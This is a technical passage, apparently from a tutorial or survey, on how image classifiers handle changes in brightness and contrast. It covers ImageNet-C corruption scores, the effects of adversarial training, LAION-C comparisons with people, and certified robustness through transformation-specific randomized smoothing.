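Wang and Bovik offer a general explanation for these differences. Changes in brightness, contrast and gamma usually come from the lighting, the camera or the display, while blur, noise and heavy compression alter the structure of the objects. A visual system that has evolved to recognise objects should compensate for the first group and be sensitive to the second. Wang (2004) based SSIM on the same hypothesis in *Image Quality Assessment*. This is plausible, but it describes what a good visual system should do more than how the human one works. Wang and Bovik also warn that most measurements of visual sensitivity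 used very simple patterns near the limit of visibility, and it isn't clear how well the results apply to photographs.

People notice when a picture has become brighter, and they may dislike the change, but they can usually still identify the object. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention how easily people deal with new Instagram filters. This is an everyday observation rather than an experimental result, but few would dispute it for moderate changes.

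### When brightness changes do affect the label

A large enough change in brightness or contrast makes an image unrecognisable, but pixel distance does not reliably indicate when this happens. Suppose the pixel values of a small photograph of a white dog in snow are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. Adding 0.1 to every value turns the whole image white and erases the dog. Clipping at 1 reduces most of the changes, so the L2 distance is only 3.2 for a CIFAR-10 image. The same shift loses no detail in a photograph of that size with values between 0.2 and 0.8, yet the L2 distance is larger, at 5.5.

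Darkening can erase a picture in the same way. If a photograph of a black cat on a dark sofa has all its pixel values below 0.25, a shift of −0.25 turns the whole image black. A pale cat on the same sofa would still be visible. A limit on b that suits one photograph may therefore be too loose for another, even when both show a cat.

Real darkness also makes an image noisier, in addition to shifting its pixel values. Light arrives as photons, and the number a camera counts varies randomly by about the square root of the count. If the light falls to a hundredth of its original level, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to a tenth. Brightening the photograph afterwards brightens the noise too. A stop sign at dusk may be hard to recognise because of this noise, even when a noiseless image with the same average brightness would be clear.

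In some tasks, the label depends partly on brightness. ImageNet has separate classes for grey wolves and white wolves, and making a grey wolf's fur paler could move the image towards the white wolf class, although people can partly allow for a change in brightness by comparing the fur with the surroundings. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that a photograph's contrast depends on the object's colour as well as the lighting. A change in contrast can therefore look the same as a change in the object.

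In some medical images, even small changes of this kind can affect the diagnosis. In a CT scan, the brightness of each point represents how strongly the tissue absorbs X-rays, measured in Hounsfield units. Without contrast dye, a healthy liver usually measures around 55 or 60, and a value below 40 is a common sign of a fatty liver. Radiologists often view the abdomen with a range of 400 units between black and white, so a 20-unit difference is a shift of 0.05, or about 13 levels. This is the mildest brightness setting that yamle uses for small photographs. It would be harmless there, but in a CT scan it could make a healthy liver look diseased.

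Even then, whether the answer should change depends on the radiologist's method. Another common method compares the liver with the spleen, which is normally slightly darker. A uniform shift changes both organs by the same amount, so it should change the answer of a classifier that learned the threshold of 40 but not of one that learned this comparison.

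## How classifiers perform when brightness and contrast change

The usual norm balls contain only very small changes in brightness and contrast, so robust accuracy is a poor guide to how a classifier handles larger ones. Researchers test this directly by changing the images and counting the errors. Most use ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019, or its small-image version, CIFAR-10-C.

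### What ImageNet-C contains

ImageNet-C applies fifteen corruptions to each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise (three kinds), blur (four kinds), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 altered versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions and supply four extra ones, including a change in saturation, for researchers to tune their methods on.

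These are the brightness and contrast settings in yamle's adapted copy of the code. The brightness numbers are amounts added to the HSV value, and the contrast numbers are values of the factor c:

| Severity | Brightness, large images | Contrast, large images | Brightness, CIFAR-10 size | Contrast, CIFAR-10 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
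| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The mildest contrast setting for large images is as strong as the middle setting for small images, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable. The code also averages red, green and blue separately, so a picture fades towards a flat tint instead of grey.

ImageNet-C's brightness corruption only lightens images, and its contrast corruption only reduces contrast. A good brightness score on ImageNet-C is therefore no direct evidence that a classifier can recognize a stop sign at dusk. Temel and colleagues' traffic-sign videos do include darkening, but far fewer researchers use them.

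### The mean corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is:

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the fifteen corruption errors. AlexNet's average error over the five severities is 56.5% for brightness and 85.3% for contrast, so its error rates sum to 282.5% and 426.5%. Suppose a new classifier has error rates of 20, 24, 28, 32 and 36% on the five brightness levels, and 40, 50, 60, 75 and 90% on the five contrast levels. These sum to 140% and 315%, and dividing by AlexNet's sums gives corruption errors of 49.6% and 73.9%. If these were the only two corruptions, the mCE would be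 61.7%. The mCE is relative to AlexNet, which scores 100%, so this doesn't mean the classifier is wrong 61.7% of the time.

A classifier can lower its mCE just by becoming more accurate overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compute a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's error on clean images to compare only the error that corruption adds.

### Early results, and a comparison with people

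Multiplying the published corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates gives back ordinary error rates, averaged over the five severities:

| Network | Clean images | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.5% | 85.3% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 38% | 68% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 39% | 67% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 32% | 61% |

For AlexNet, brightness was the easiest of the fifteen corruptions and contrast was the fifth hardest. Some of this gap comes from the chosen settings. The strongest contrast setting leaves so few distinct intensity levels in a picture that networks trained only on normal photographs are unlikely to classify it well.

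Brightness and contrast were also among the few corruptions to which networks had become more robust. Brightening lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 13 percentage points and ResNet-50's by only 8, while low contrast lowered AlexNet's by 42 points and ResNet-50's by 37. Averaged over all fifteen corruptions, however, ResNet-50 had a relative score of 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks.

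Even small brightness changes could alter a network's answer. In a companion test called ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich made sequences of about 30 frames in which a photograph gradually brightens. Their figures imply that ResNet-50 changed its answer between neighbouring frames about 3% of the time, or roughly once per sequence.

The published files are lightly compressed JPEGs, and the compression can affect measured accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), by Nicolas Ford and colleagues, describes a network that classified 57% of images correctly when the strongest Gaussian noise was applied directly, but only 10% when the images came from the compressed files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. The effect on brightness and contrast is probably much smaller. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in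 Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues applied the corruptions directly and measured error rates of 30% for brightness and 56% for contrast with their own ResNet-50, compared with 32% and 61% in the table.

In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared people with neural networks on twelve kinds of image change, including reduced contrast, and found that people were more robust to nearly all of them. Training a network on one kind of change improved its performance on that kind but usually not on the others.

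### Does training inside a norm ball help?

Early reports disagreed about whether training a network to resist small perturbations also helps it handle larger, more ordinary changes. Ford and colleagues found that Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, did better than an ordinary network on common corruptions overall. Others tested robust ImageNet networks and saw no benefit.

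In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) traced much of the disagreement to the budget. Earlier researchers had used existing networks, with budgets chosen for resisting attacks. Kireev and colleagues trained networks with many budgets. On CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 74.5%. Robust training with an L-infinity budget of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but the usual 8/255 gave only 73.8%. Larger budgets reduce accuracy on clean images, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it.

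The average, however, conceals large differences between corruptions. These are the results for networks trained with L2 budgets:

| L2 budget in training | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Fog | Contrast | Average of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 47.1% | 93.3% | 88.5% | 76.4% | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 59.6% | 93.2% | 86.7% | 72.3% | 78.2% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 92.0% | 77.5% | 63.5% | 83.4% |
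| 0.5 | 83.8% | 85.4% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 78.4% | 79.0% | 54.1% | 44.0% | 73.7% |

A perturbation budget of 0.1 gives the highest average accuracy, 9 points above ordinary training, but lowers accuracy on low-contrast images by 13 points. Compared with ordinary training, the usual budget of 0.5 raises the average by 5 points and lowers accuracy on low-contrast images by 26. Accuracy on these images falls with each increase in the budget, starting with one too small for the perturbations to be visible. Selecting the network with the highest average accuracy would therefore mean accepting considerably worse accuracy on low-contrast images.

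The choice of norm matters less than the budget or the dataset. At their best budgets, L2 training reached 83.4% accuracy and L-infinity training 82.7%. On 100 ImageNet classes, Kireev and colleagues measured 47.5% for ordinary training, 47.7% for L-infinity and 48.4% for L2, so most of the benefit seen on small images disappeared.

It may seem odd that training within an L2 distance of 0.1 helps at all against corruptions that are typically ten times further away. For random noise, Ford and colleagues have a good explanation. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat near an image and lies at an L2 distance r. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ then crosses the boundary with probability

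Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. If σ is 0.04 and the network is wrong on 1% of noisy copies, r is only about 0.09, although a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 2.2 away from the original. Nearly all of that distance runs parallel to the boundary. Doubling r to 0.19 reduces the error rate from 1% to about two in a million. A small increase in the distance to the nearest error can therefore make a network far more reliable under much larger noise. Ford and colleagues found that several real networks came close to this formula.

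The explanation depends on the noise being random. Changing the contrast moves the image in a particular direction, which may lead straight to the boundary, so the formula gives no reason to expect an improvement for contrast changes.

Training on random noise also has mixed effects. Kireev and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to every training image raised average accuracy to 80.5%, and adding it to half of them raised it to 85.0%. A network that sees only noisy images can become too specialised in noise of that strength. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit, since Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen tests. Accuracy on contrast fell, to 58.4% and 66.3% respectively. Siedel and colleagues, who trained with random perturbations drawn from several norm balls at once, also reported better average accuracy on common corruptions.

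### Why contrast gets worse

Yin and colleagues explain these trade-offs by treating an image as a sum of wave patterns. Broad, low-frequency waves represent gradual changes, such as a sky getting paler towards the horizon, and fine, high-frequency waves represent sharp details and grain. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal amounts of every frequency, so it adds far more fine detail than a photograph normally has.

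Lowering the contrast produces the perturbation (c − 1)(x − m), which is a faint negative of the picture. It therefore has the same mix of frequencies as the picture, mostly low ones. Fog is also mostly low-frequency. According to Yin and colleagues, a network trained on noise or adversarial examples learns to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns, so it does worse when a corruption affects those patterns.

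They trained several CIFAR-10 networks and measured their accuracy on each corruption. AutoAugment, in the last row, is a method that applies a varied mixture of changes to the training images, such as rotations and colour adjustments:

| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Brightness | Contrast | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 67.7% | 94.9% | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 92.3% | 92.4% | 57.0% | 71.9% |
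| With adversarial examples | 87.3% | 82.8% | 87.1% | 77.0% | 72.6% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 78.3% | 96.4% | 95.3% | 94.6% |

The network trained on adversarial examples is 9 points less accurate than the ordinary network on uncorrupted images. Lowering the contrast reduces its accuracy by another 10 points, compared with 14 for the ordinary network, so its lower contrast score is entirely due to that initial gap. It is less robust to fog, however, which reduces its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 6 for the ordinary network.

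Other experiments found a much larger drop in contrast accuracy. Changes in contrast lowered accuracy by 30 points for Kireev and colleagues' network with an L2 budget of 0.1, and by 19 points for their ordinary network. Ford and colleagues report 55.3% accuracy for a robust network at the strongest contrast setting and 85.7% for an ordinary one. The 85.7% is hard to reconcile with the other two papers, where ordinary networks averaged 82.3% and 76.4% over all five settings, including the mild ones. The networks and budgets differ between papers, and perhaps the test images do too.

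To test the frequency explanation, Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed L2 size to the images and restricted it to a chosen band of frequencies. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the networks trained on noise or adversarial examples. With high-frequency noise, the ordinary network made more errors than the others. They also filtered fine detail out of a CIFAR-10 network's inputs, which raised its accuracy on defocus blur from 84.6% to 90.6% but lowered its accuracy on contrast changes from 82.3% to 69.2%. Filtering out broad patterns instead of fine detail raised accuracy on contrast changes from 44.5% to 49.1% for ImageNet, but lowered it for the CIFAR-10 network.

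One of Yin and colleagues' own experiments contradicts the simple version of the explanation. They trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency patterns, but its accuracy on actual fog at the strongest setting fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies, because photographs hold so much of their information there. The explanation also doesn't fully account for brightness. An even shift in brightness has the lowest frequency of all, yet it barely affected any of the networks in the table.

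When the training budget is large, there may be a more direct reason for the fall in contrast accuracy. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, an attacker can lower one side of an edge by 8 levels and raise the other by 8, which erases any edge of up to 16 levels. Robust training therefore teaches a network not to depend on edges that faint. CIFAR-10-C's strongest contrast setting shrinks every edge to 15% of its strength, so an edge of 107 levels ends up at 16. Most edges in an ordinary photograph are weaker than 107 levels, so the network has to recognise the object from the kind of faint edges it was trained not to depend on. This can't be the only reason, because Kireev and colleagues saw contrast accuracy fall with an L2 budget of 0.01, which is too small to erase any visible edge.

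### When someone chooses the change

All these scores are averages over fixed settings, but they also limit how much an attacker could lower accuracy by choosing the worst brightness for each image. Yin and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network has an average error rate of 5.1% over the five brightness levels. Even if every error fell on a different image, at most 25% of images would be misclassified at one or more levels, so accuracy against this attacker is between 75% and 95%. The same reasoning for contrast gives a range of 11% to 82%, which is too wide to be very useful. Both ranges cover only the five listed settings. Ruling out errors at all the settings in between requires a different kind of method, such as TSS.

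Hosseini and Poovendran's colour attack changes only hue and saturation, so the drop to 5.7% accuracy does not measure robustness to brightness or contrast. Later papers sometimes describe the attack loosely.

A picture can look brighter or darker even when its HSV value stays fixed. Pure yellow and pure blue both have the maximum value of 1, but on a standard screen the yellow gives off about 13 times as much visible light. A hue shift that turns a yellow frog blue also makes it much darker. Some of the network's errors could come from these changes in brightness, and the attack doesn't separate their effect from that of the unusual colours.

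Yin and colleagues found a simpler attack that adds a single wave pattern to every image. Certain patterns with an L2 norm of 24 reduced ImageNet accuracy to below 10%, although people could still recognise the objects. A uniform brightness shift with the same L2 norm would change every pixel value by about 0.06, or 0.11 if the norm applies to each colour separately. That is close to the mildest brightness setting in ImageNet-C. Their ordinary ImageNet network averaged 70% accuracy across all five brightness settings, most of which are far stronger. Two changes of about the same L2 size thus had very different effects on the network, though people can recognise the object after either one.

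Robust training offers limited protection against deliberate changes outside the norm ball. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) devised four new attacks, including fog and snow shaped to cause errors, and tested them on networks that had not trained on them. They found that existing defences gave little robustness to these attacks, and that L-infinity scores alone were a narrow measure of robustness. But in a separate paper from the same year, cited by Kireev and colleagues, several of the same researchers found that training in a norm ball often helped against deliberately chosen stretching and JPEG distortions, though it sometimes made a network less robust to another kind of attack.

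A later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, with Max Kaufmann as first author, expanded the collection to eighteen new attacks and again found that the usual robustness measures did not capture how well networks handled them. The attacks in both versions are more elaborate than a uniform change in exposure. The results are evidence that robustness in a norm ball may not carry over to other changes, but they don't measure how often it fails to carry over to changes in brightness and contrast.

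### Whether the test still contains anything new

ImageNet-C was meant to measure how networks handle corruptions they have never seen, which works only if the training images don't contain those corruptions. In 2021, Eric Mintun and colleagues found that several methods of altering training images did well on the benchmark largely because the alterations resembled its corruptions.

AutoAugment raised contrast accuracy from 82.3% to 95.3% in the table above. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast steps before training because the test contains the same changes. But they don't mention removing two other steps on AutoAugment's standard list, automatic contrast stretching and histogram equalisation, which spreads a picture's values more evenly over the available range. The network may therefore have trained on a fair number of images with altered contrast.

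They also trained networks on every corruption they could generate except one, then tested them on that one. When contrast was left out, accuracy on it was 90.2%, compared with 82.3% for ordinary training. The training still included brightness and fog, and fog lowers a picture's contrast. When brightness was left out, accuracy on it was 94.1%, slightly worse than with ordinary training. How much a network gains depends on how closely the corruptions in training resemble the one in the test.

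Models trained on web images raise the same problem on a far larger scale. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images that many recent models train on, and easily found pictures resembling those in ImageNet-C. Such pictures occur naturally because people often upload blurred, noisy and badly exposed photographs. The models they tested averaged near or above 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C even at the higher severities, and the better models had become hard to tell apart.

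Evaluations of recent models tend to report averages or concentrate on harder corruptions, so separate figures for brightness and contrast have become scarce. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), which tests vision-language models, describes them as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain so many examples. It tests only noise, blur and snow, where these models have more trouble. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises several larger evaluations. One covers 84 versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, under ten corruptions, and finds that the design of the image-processing part strongly affects how sensitive a model is to blur. Another finds only a weak correlation between a model's accuracy and its robustness, so it would be unsafe to assume without testing that an accurate new model handles low contrast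 well.

Li, Klein and colleagues built LAION-C from six distortions that are rare even on the web. The closest to a brightness change is the luminance checkerboard. It divides a photograph into 14 by 14 cells and alternately brightens and darkens them, by 50 levels at the mildest setting and by 150 to 255 at the strongest. They tested neural networks and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose from sixteen broad classes such as dog, boat and chair:

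| Model or person | Luminance checkerboard | Average of all six distortions |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L (CLIP, then ImageNet training) | 98.6% | 57.8% |
| EVA-G | 97.2% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 54.1% |
| Best person | 63.4% | 55.2% |
| Average person | 53.1% | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.4% | 19.9% |

ViT-L and EVA-G are large image classifiers trained on web-scale or similarly broad data, while this ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet. The order is almost the opposite of what Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018. Even Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, 2024 models that newer ones have replaced, did much better than the best person.

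These figures don't establish that models now outperform people under ordinary changes in lighting. The checkerboard creates borders that have nothing to do with the object, which disrupts the comparisons between neighbouring surfaces that human vision relies on. An even change in lighting leaves those comparisons mostly intact. The results do show that neural networks don't necessarily fail when brightness changes by far more than a norm ball allows, since even the mildest setting moves pixel values by 50 levels, more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

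Whether a corruption is new to a model matters only for some purposes. Someone choosing a classifier for a car camera wants it to work in fog and glare, whether through general ability or because it has seen a million washed-out photographs. A researcher who wants to know how it will handle a fault that nobody anticipated needs an unfamiliar test, and a test stops being unfamiliar once a model has trained on its corruptions. To check that LAION-C was solvable, Li, Klein and colleagues trained another large network, ViT-H, on the same six distortions, and its accuracy on the checkerboard rose from 88.2% to 97.8%. They ask others not to train on the dataset.

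## Defining corruptions by the range of a transformation

Adding 0.1 to every pixel value takes a photograph far outside the usual norm balls, yet the whole change comes down to one number. A threat model can limit that number instead of the pixel distance. Write φ(x, α) for the image that a transformation φ makes from x with the setting α. The classifier must then give the true label for

every φ(x, α) with α in S

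where S is a stated range. For brightness within 40%, φ adds α to every pixel value, and S runs from −0.4 to 0.4. Robust accuracy and certified accuracy mean the same as before, with this set in place of the norm ball.

For an ImageNet photograph, the set of brightness changes includes images up to an L2 distance of 155 from the original, but they all lie on one straight line if we ignore clipping. The set contains no image with a single white pixel added or with any grain. If contrast can change too, the images lie on a two-dimensional surface.

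A set this small can sometimes be checked completely. In an ordinary image file, a brightness shift within 40% can produce only 205 different pictures, from 102 levels darker to 102 levels brighter. A program could run the classifier on all of them, including the effects of clipping, and get an exact answer. But the work grows quickly with the number of settings, and five settings with 20 values each give 3.2 million images. Li and colleagues add that when the settings vary continuously, testing a grid of values can't prove that the classifier is always right, because it might fail between two of them. Most researchers have therefore looked for proofs that cover a whole range.

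### One function for every pixel

A range of brightness shifts is quite a narrow threat model. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a broader one, which they call a functional threat model. It allows an attacker to choose almost any function f, but the attacker must apply the same f to every pixel:

(x₁, …, x_d) → (f(x₁), …, f(x_d))

Brightness, contrast and gamma changes all apply a single function to the colour of every pixel. Two pixels with the same colour in the original must therefore still match afterwards, so an attacker can turn all the red pixels light red but can't lighten only one of them. Laidlaw and Feizi argue that people notice such uniform changes less, which allows each pixel to change more.

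The function f may not move any colour by more than ε, and it must move similar colours in similar ways. The first limit alone keeps every altered image inside the L-infinity ball of radius ε, but a large ε can still do damage. With ε = 0.1, for example, f could map both 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.5 and erase every edge between those two values. The second limit makes this harder.

The ReColorAdv attack picks new colours for a grid of points in colour space and interpolates between them. It reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.0%. Converting the images to grey before classifying them didn't help against the attack and lowered accuracy on clean images.

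Laidlaw and Feizi also combined the two kinds of threat model. For example, an attacker might brighten a grey picture by up to 10%, multiplying every pixel value by the same factor, and then change each value separately by up to 0.03. The first step can raise a pixel at 0.8 by 0.08, which is more than the separate changes allow, and the second can add a pattern that no single function applied to every pixel could produce. They proved that the combination allows images that neither part allows if some pixel is bright enough (above 0.3 in this example). One combined attack left a CIFAR-10 network with 3.6% accuracy even after robust training.

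All of these are attack results. Guarantees for brightness and contrast mostly come from a different technique.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier h into a new classifier g by taking a vote. A program makes many random variations of the input, runs h on each one, and returns the most common answer. In the original version, the variations come from adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Suppose h gives the leading answer with probability at least p_A, and any other answer with probability at most p_B. Then no perturbation with an L2 size below R can change the answer of g, where

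R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point 2.33 standard deviations above its centre.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose h is right on 99% of the noisy copies of a frog photograph. In the worst case, all its mistakes lie behind a flat boundary at a distance of 2.33σ from the photograph. As the photograph moves towards this boundary, its noisy copies move with it and the share of wrong votes rises, but they become a majority only once the photograph itself crosses the boundary. Ford and colleagues used a flat boundary to approximate the boundaries of real networks. Here it is the worst case, so the guarantee holds whatever shape the real boundary has.

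The guarantee applies to the vote, not to h, and means only that the vote's answer stays the same, whether or not that answer is correct.

### Random pixels and random brightness

The noise doesn't have to be in the pixels. If each voter sees the photograph with one random brightness shift applied to the whole picture, the same formula gives a guarantee in units of brightness. With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two choices compare as follows for an ImageNet photograph:

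| What varies at random | Standard deviation | Guarantee | Largest uniform shift covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel value separately | 0.5 | L2 distance of 1.16 | 0.003, or 0.8 levels |
| The brightness of the whole image | 0.3 | brightness shift of 0.70 | 0.70, or 178 levels |

Pixel noise does so badly because it hardly changes the overall brightness. The increases and decreases from 150,528 separate random numbers nearly cancel, so the average brightness of a noisy copy typically differs from the original's by only 0.0013, a third of a level. The votes all come from pictures about as bright as the original, so their agreement is not evidence about a noticeably brighter picture.

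The comparison slightly understates the value of pixel noise, because its guarantee covers every perturbation up to 1.16, not just uniform shifts. But few networks are right 99% of the time under noise that heavy. Li and colleagues used pixel noise of 0.5 in their certificates for rotated ImageNet photographs, and that classifier got only 46.2% of unaltered images right, compared with 72.2% for their brightness classifier, which used brightness noise of 0.4. Training on rotated pictures may account for part of the difference.

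### How TSS works

TSS stands for transformation-specific smoothing. To certify a classifier for brightness changes, Li and colleagues first train the base network on images with random brightness shifts, because an ordinary network's predictions would change too often between shifts for a vote among them to be useful. For each test image, they then draw 100,000 random shifts, apply each to the image and count how often the network predicts each class.

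The count gives only an estimate of p_A, so the calculation uses a lower bound that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If 99,000 of the 100,000 votes are for "frog", the bound is about 0.989. All other answers together then have a probability of at most 0.011, which serves as p_B. With brightness noise of 0.4, the guarantee covers shifts of up to 0.4 × Φ⁻¹(0.989), or about 0.92.

The proof depends on brightness shifts adding up. If an attacker adds 0.3 and a voter's random shift is −0.1, the voter's input is the original shifted by 0.2. The attacker has only moved the centre of the bell curve from 0 to 0.3. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always has the same effect as applying it once with some other setting.

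Brightness and contrast together are resolvable too, but they don't simply add. TSS writes the combined change as e^k(x + b), where k sets the contrast and b the brightness. If the attacker uses k and b, and a voter then uses k′ and b′, the result is

e^k′ (e^k (x + b) + b′) = e^(k+k′) (x + b + e^(−k) b′)

The contrast settings add, but the voter's brightness shift now counts e^(−k) times as much. If the attacker lowers the contrast to 60%, every random shift becomes 1.67 times as large relative to the picture. TSS therefore works out how far p_A could fall when the brightness noise has this new spread. Call the lowered value p̃_A. The answer is certain to stay the same if

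√[(k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))²] < Φ⁻¹(p̃_A)

where σ and τ are the standard deviations of the contrast and brightness noise.

Li and colleagues set both to 0.4 for ImageNet. Suppose an attacker adds 0.4 to every value and then multiplies by 0.6, so that k = −0.51, b = 0.4 and the left side is 1.41. If p_A is 0.99, p̃_A is only 0.878 and the right side is 1.16, so there is no guarantee. If p_A is 0.999, p̃_A is 0.952 and the right side is 1.66, which is enough. The network therefore has to predict the same class almost every time. To certify a whole rectangle of settings, TSS needs to check only two of its corners with a slightly stricter version of this condition, because larger changes are always harder to certify.

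### Results for brightness and contrast

Li and colleagues tested 500 images from each dataset. They also attacked both their own classifiers and ordinary networks, by trying 100 random settings per image with a preference for extreme ones, and by searching step by step for the setting that raised the loss most. The table gives the lower accuracy from these adaptive attacks:

| Allowed change | TSS, certified | TSS, under attack | Ordinary network, under attack |
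|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness within 40% | 87.0% | 87.4% | 42.6% |
| CIFAR-10, brightness and contrast within 40% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 9.6% |
| ImageNet, brightness within 40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| ImageNet, brightness and contrast within 40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |

On unaltered images, the ordinary networks scored 88.6% on CIFAR-10 and 74.4% on ImageNet. Each figure is based on only 500 images and could be off by about 4 points, but the gaps between the two kinds of classifier are much larger.

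The ImageNet classifier's guaranteed accuracy for brightness shifts of up to 40% was only 2.2 points below its accuracy on clean images. A 40% shift is 102 levels, about 25 times the usual L-infinity budget for ImageNet. The best classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard loses nearly 17 points under attacks within that much smaller budget, so it is evidently far easier to resist one kind of large change than every small change.

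Most of the improvement over ordinary networks probably comes from the training rather than the vote. Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, used a similar method for gamma correction and found that their trained network was almost as robust in practice without voting. The vote adds the guarantee but is slow. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Li and colleagues 45 seconds on average for brightness and over 5 minutes for brightness and contrast together.

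### Pixel values that no photograph has

Li and colleagues state that their TSS results cover brightness and contrast changes without clipping the pixel values to between 0 and 1 afterwards. If an attacker adds 0.4 to a pixel at 0.8, the classifier receives 1.2, which an ordinary image file can't store.

The proof fails when pixel values are clipped, because two clipped shifts in a row don't always equal a single shift by their sum. Raising 0.9 by 0.3 gives 1 after clipping, and lowering that by 0.3 gives 0.7 instead of 0.9. The certificate therefore covers a real brightened photograph only if no pixel in it has clipped. A picture with values between 0.2 and 0.8 can be brightened or darkened by up to 0.2, half the certified range, without clipping. A picture that contains both pure black and pure white can't be shifted in either direction without clipping. If only a few pixels clip, the classifier's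 prediction will probably stay the same, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

Leaving out clipping also makes the problem much easier. A program could subtract the image's mean from every pixel value and divide by the standard deviation before classifying. Unclipped brightness shifts and contrast changes of any size would then have no effect, so the guarantee would cover all of them without any voting. This step might reduce accuracy on clean images, but it shows that unclipped changes, which lose no detail, leave out most of the difficulty of real lighting.

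The attacks on the ordinary networks appear to use the same unclipped formula, so some of the errors may come from values absent from those networks' training data. Li and colleagues also tested an ordinary ImageNet network on the strongest brightness setting in ImageNet-C, which does clip, and it scored 56.8%. This is far above 18.4%, but the test used a single setting rather than the worst of many, and it included no darkening.

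On the same test, a TSS network trained on blur, sideways movement, brightness and contrast together scored only 35.8%. It was less accurate on clean images, at 61.6%, but it also lost more accuracy, 26 points against the ordinary network's 18. On the strongest contrast setting, the two networks scored only 5.0% and 4.2%. On CIFAR-10, the TSS network did worse on brightness (71.8% against 82.4%) but much better on contrast (49.8% against 23.8%). Li and colleagues suggest that such severe changes make images hard even for people to recognise. That may be true of the contrast setting, but an ordinary network still recognised more than half of the brightened photographs. A likelier reason for the TSS network's low brightness score is that the test adds 0.5 to the HSV value, while the network's certificate covered shifts of at most 0.2 in the pixel values.

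Semantify-NN, a method by Mohapatra and colleagues, does include clipping. It puts extra layers in front of the classifier that take the brightness or contrast setting as input and compute the altered image. Only the setting then varies, so a limit on it is a norm ball with one or two dimensions, which existing programs for proving robustness in norm balls can handle. These proofs involve no random sampling, but they are looser and harder to extend to large networks. From the published averages, Li and colleagues calculate that Semantify-NN certifies at most 74% of MNIST digits for brightness within 50% and contrast within 5%. TSS certifies 97.6% with both within 50%, but it leaves out clipping, which makes the problem easier.

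Gamma correction avoids clipping because it leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. Applying two corrections in a row multiplies their powers, so raising a value to the power 2 and then to the power 0.5 returns the original. Muravev and Petiushko therefore drew the power from a distribution over positive numbers with a median of 1. With p_A = 0.99, their certificate covers every power from 0.12 to 2.58.

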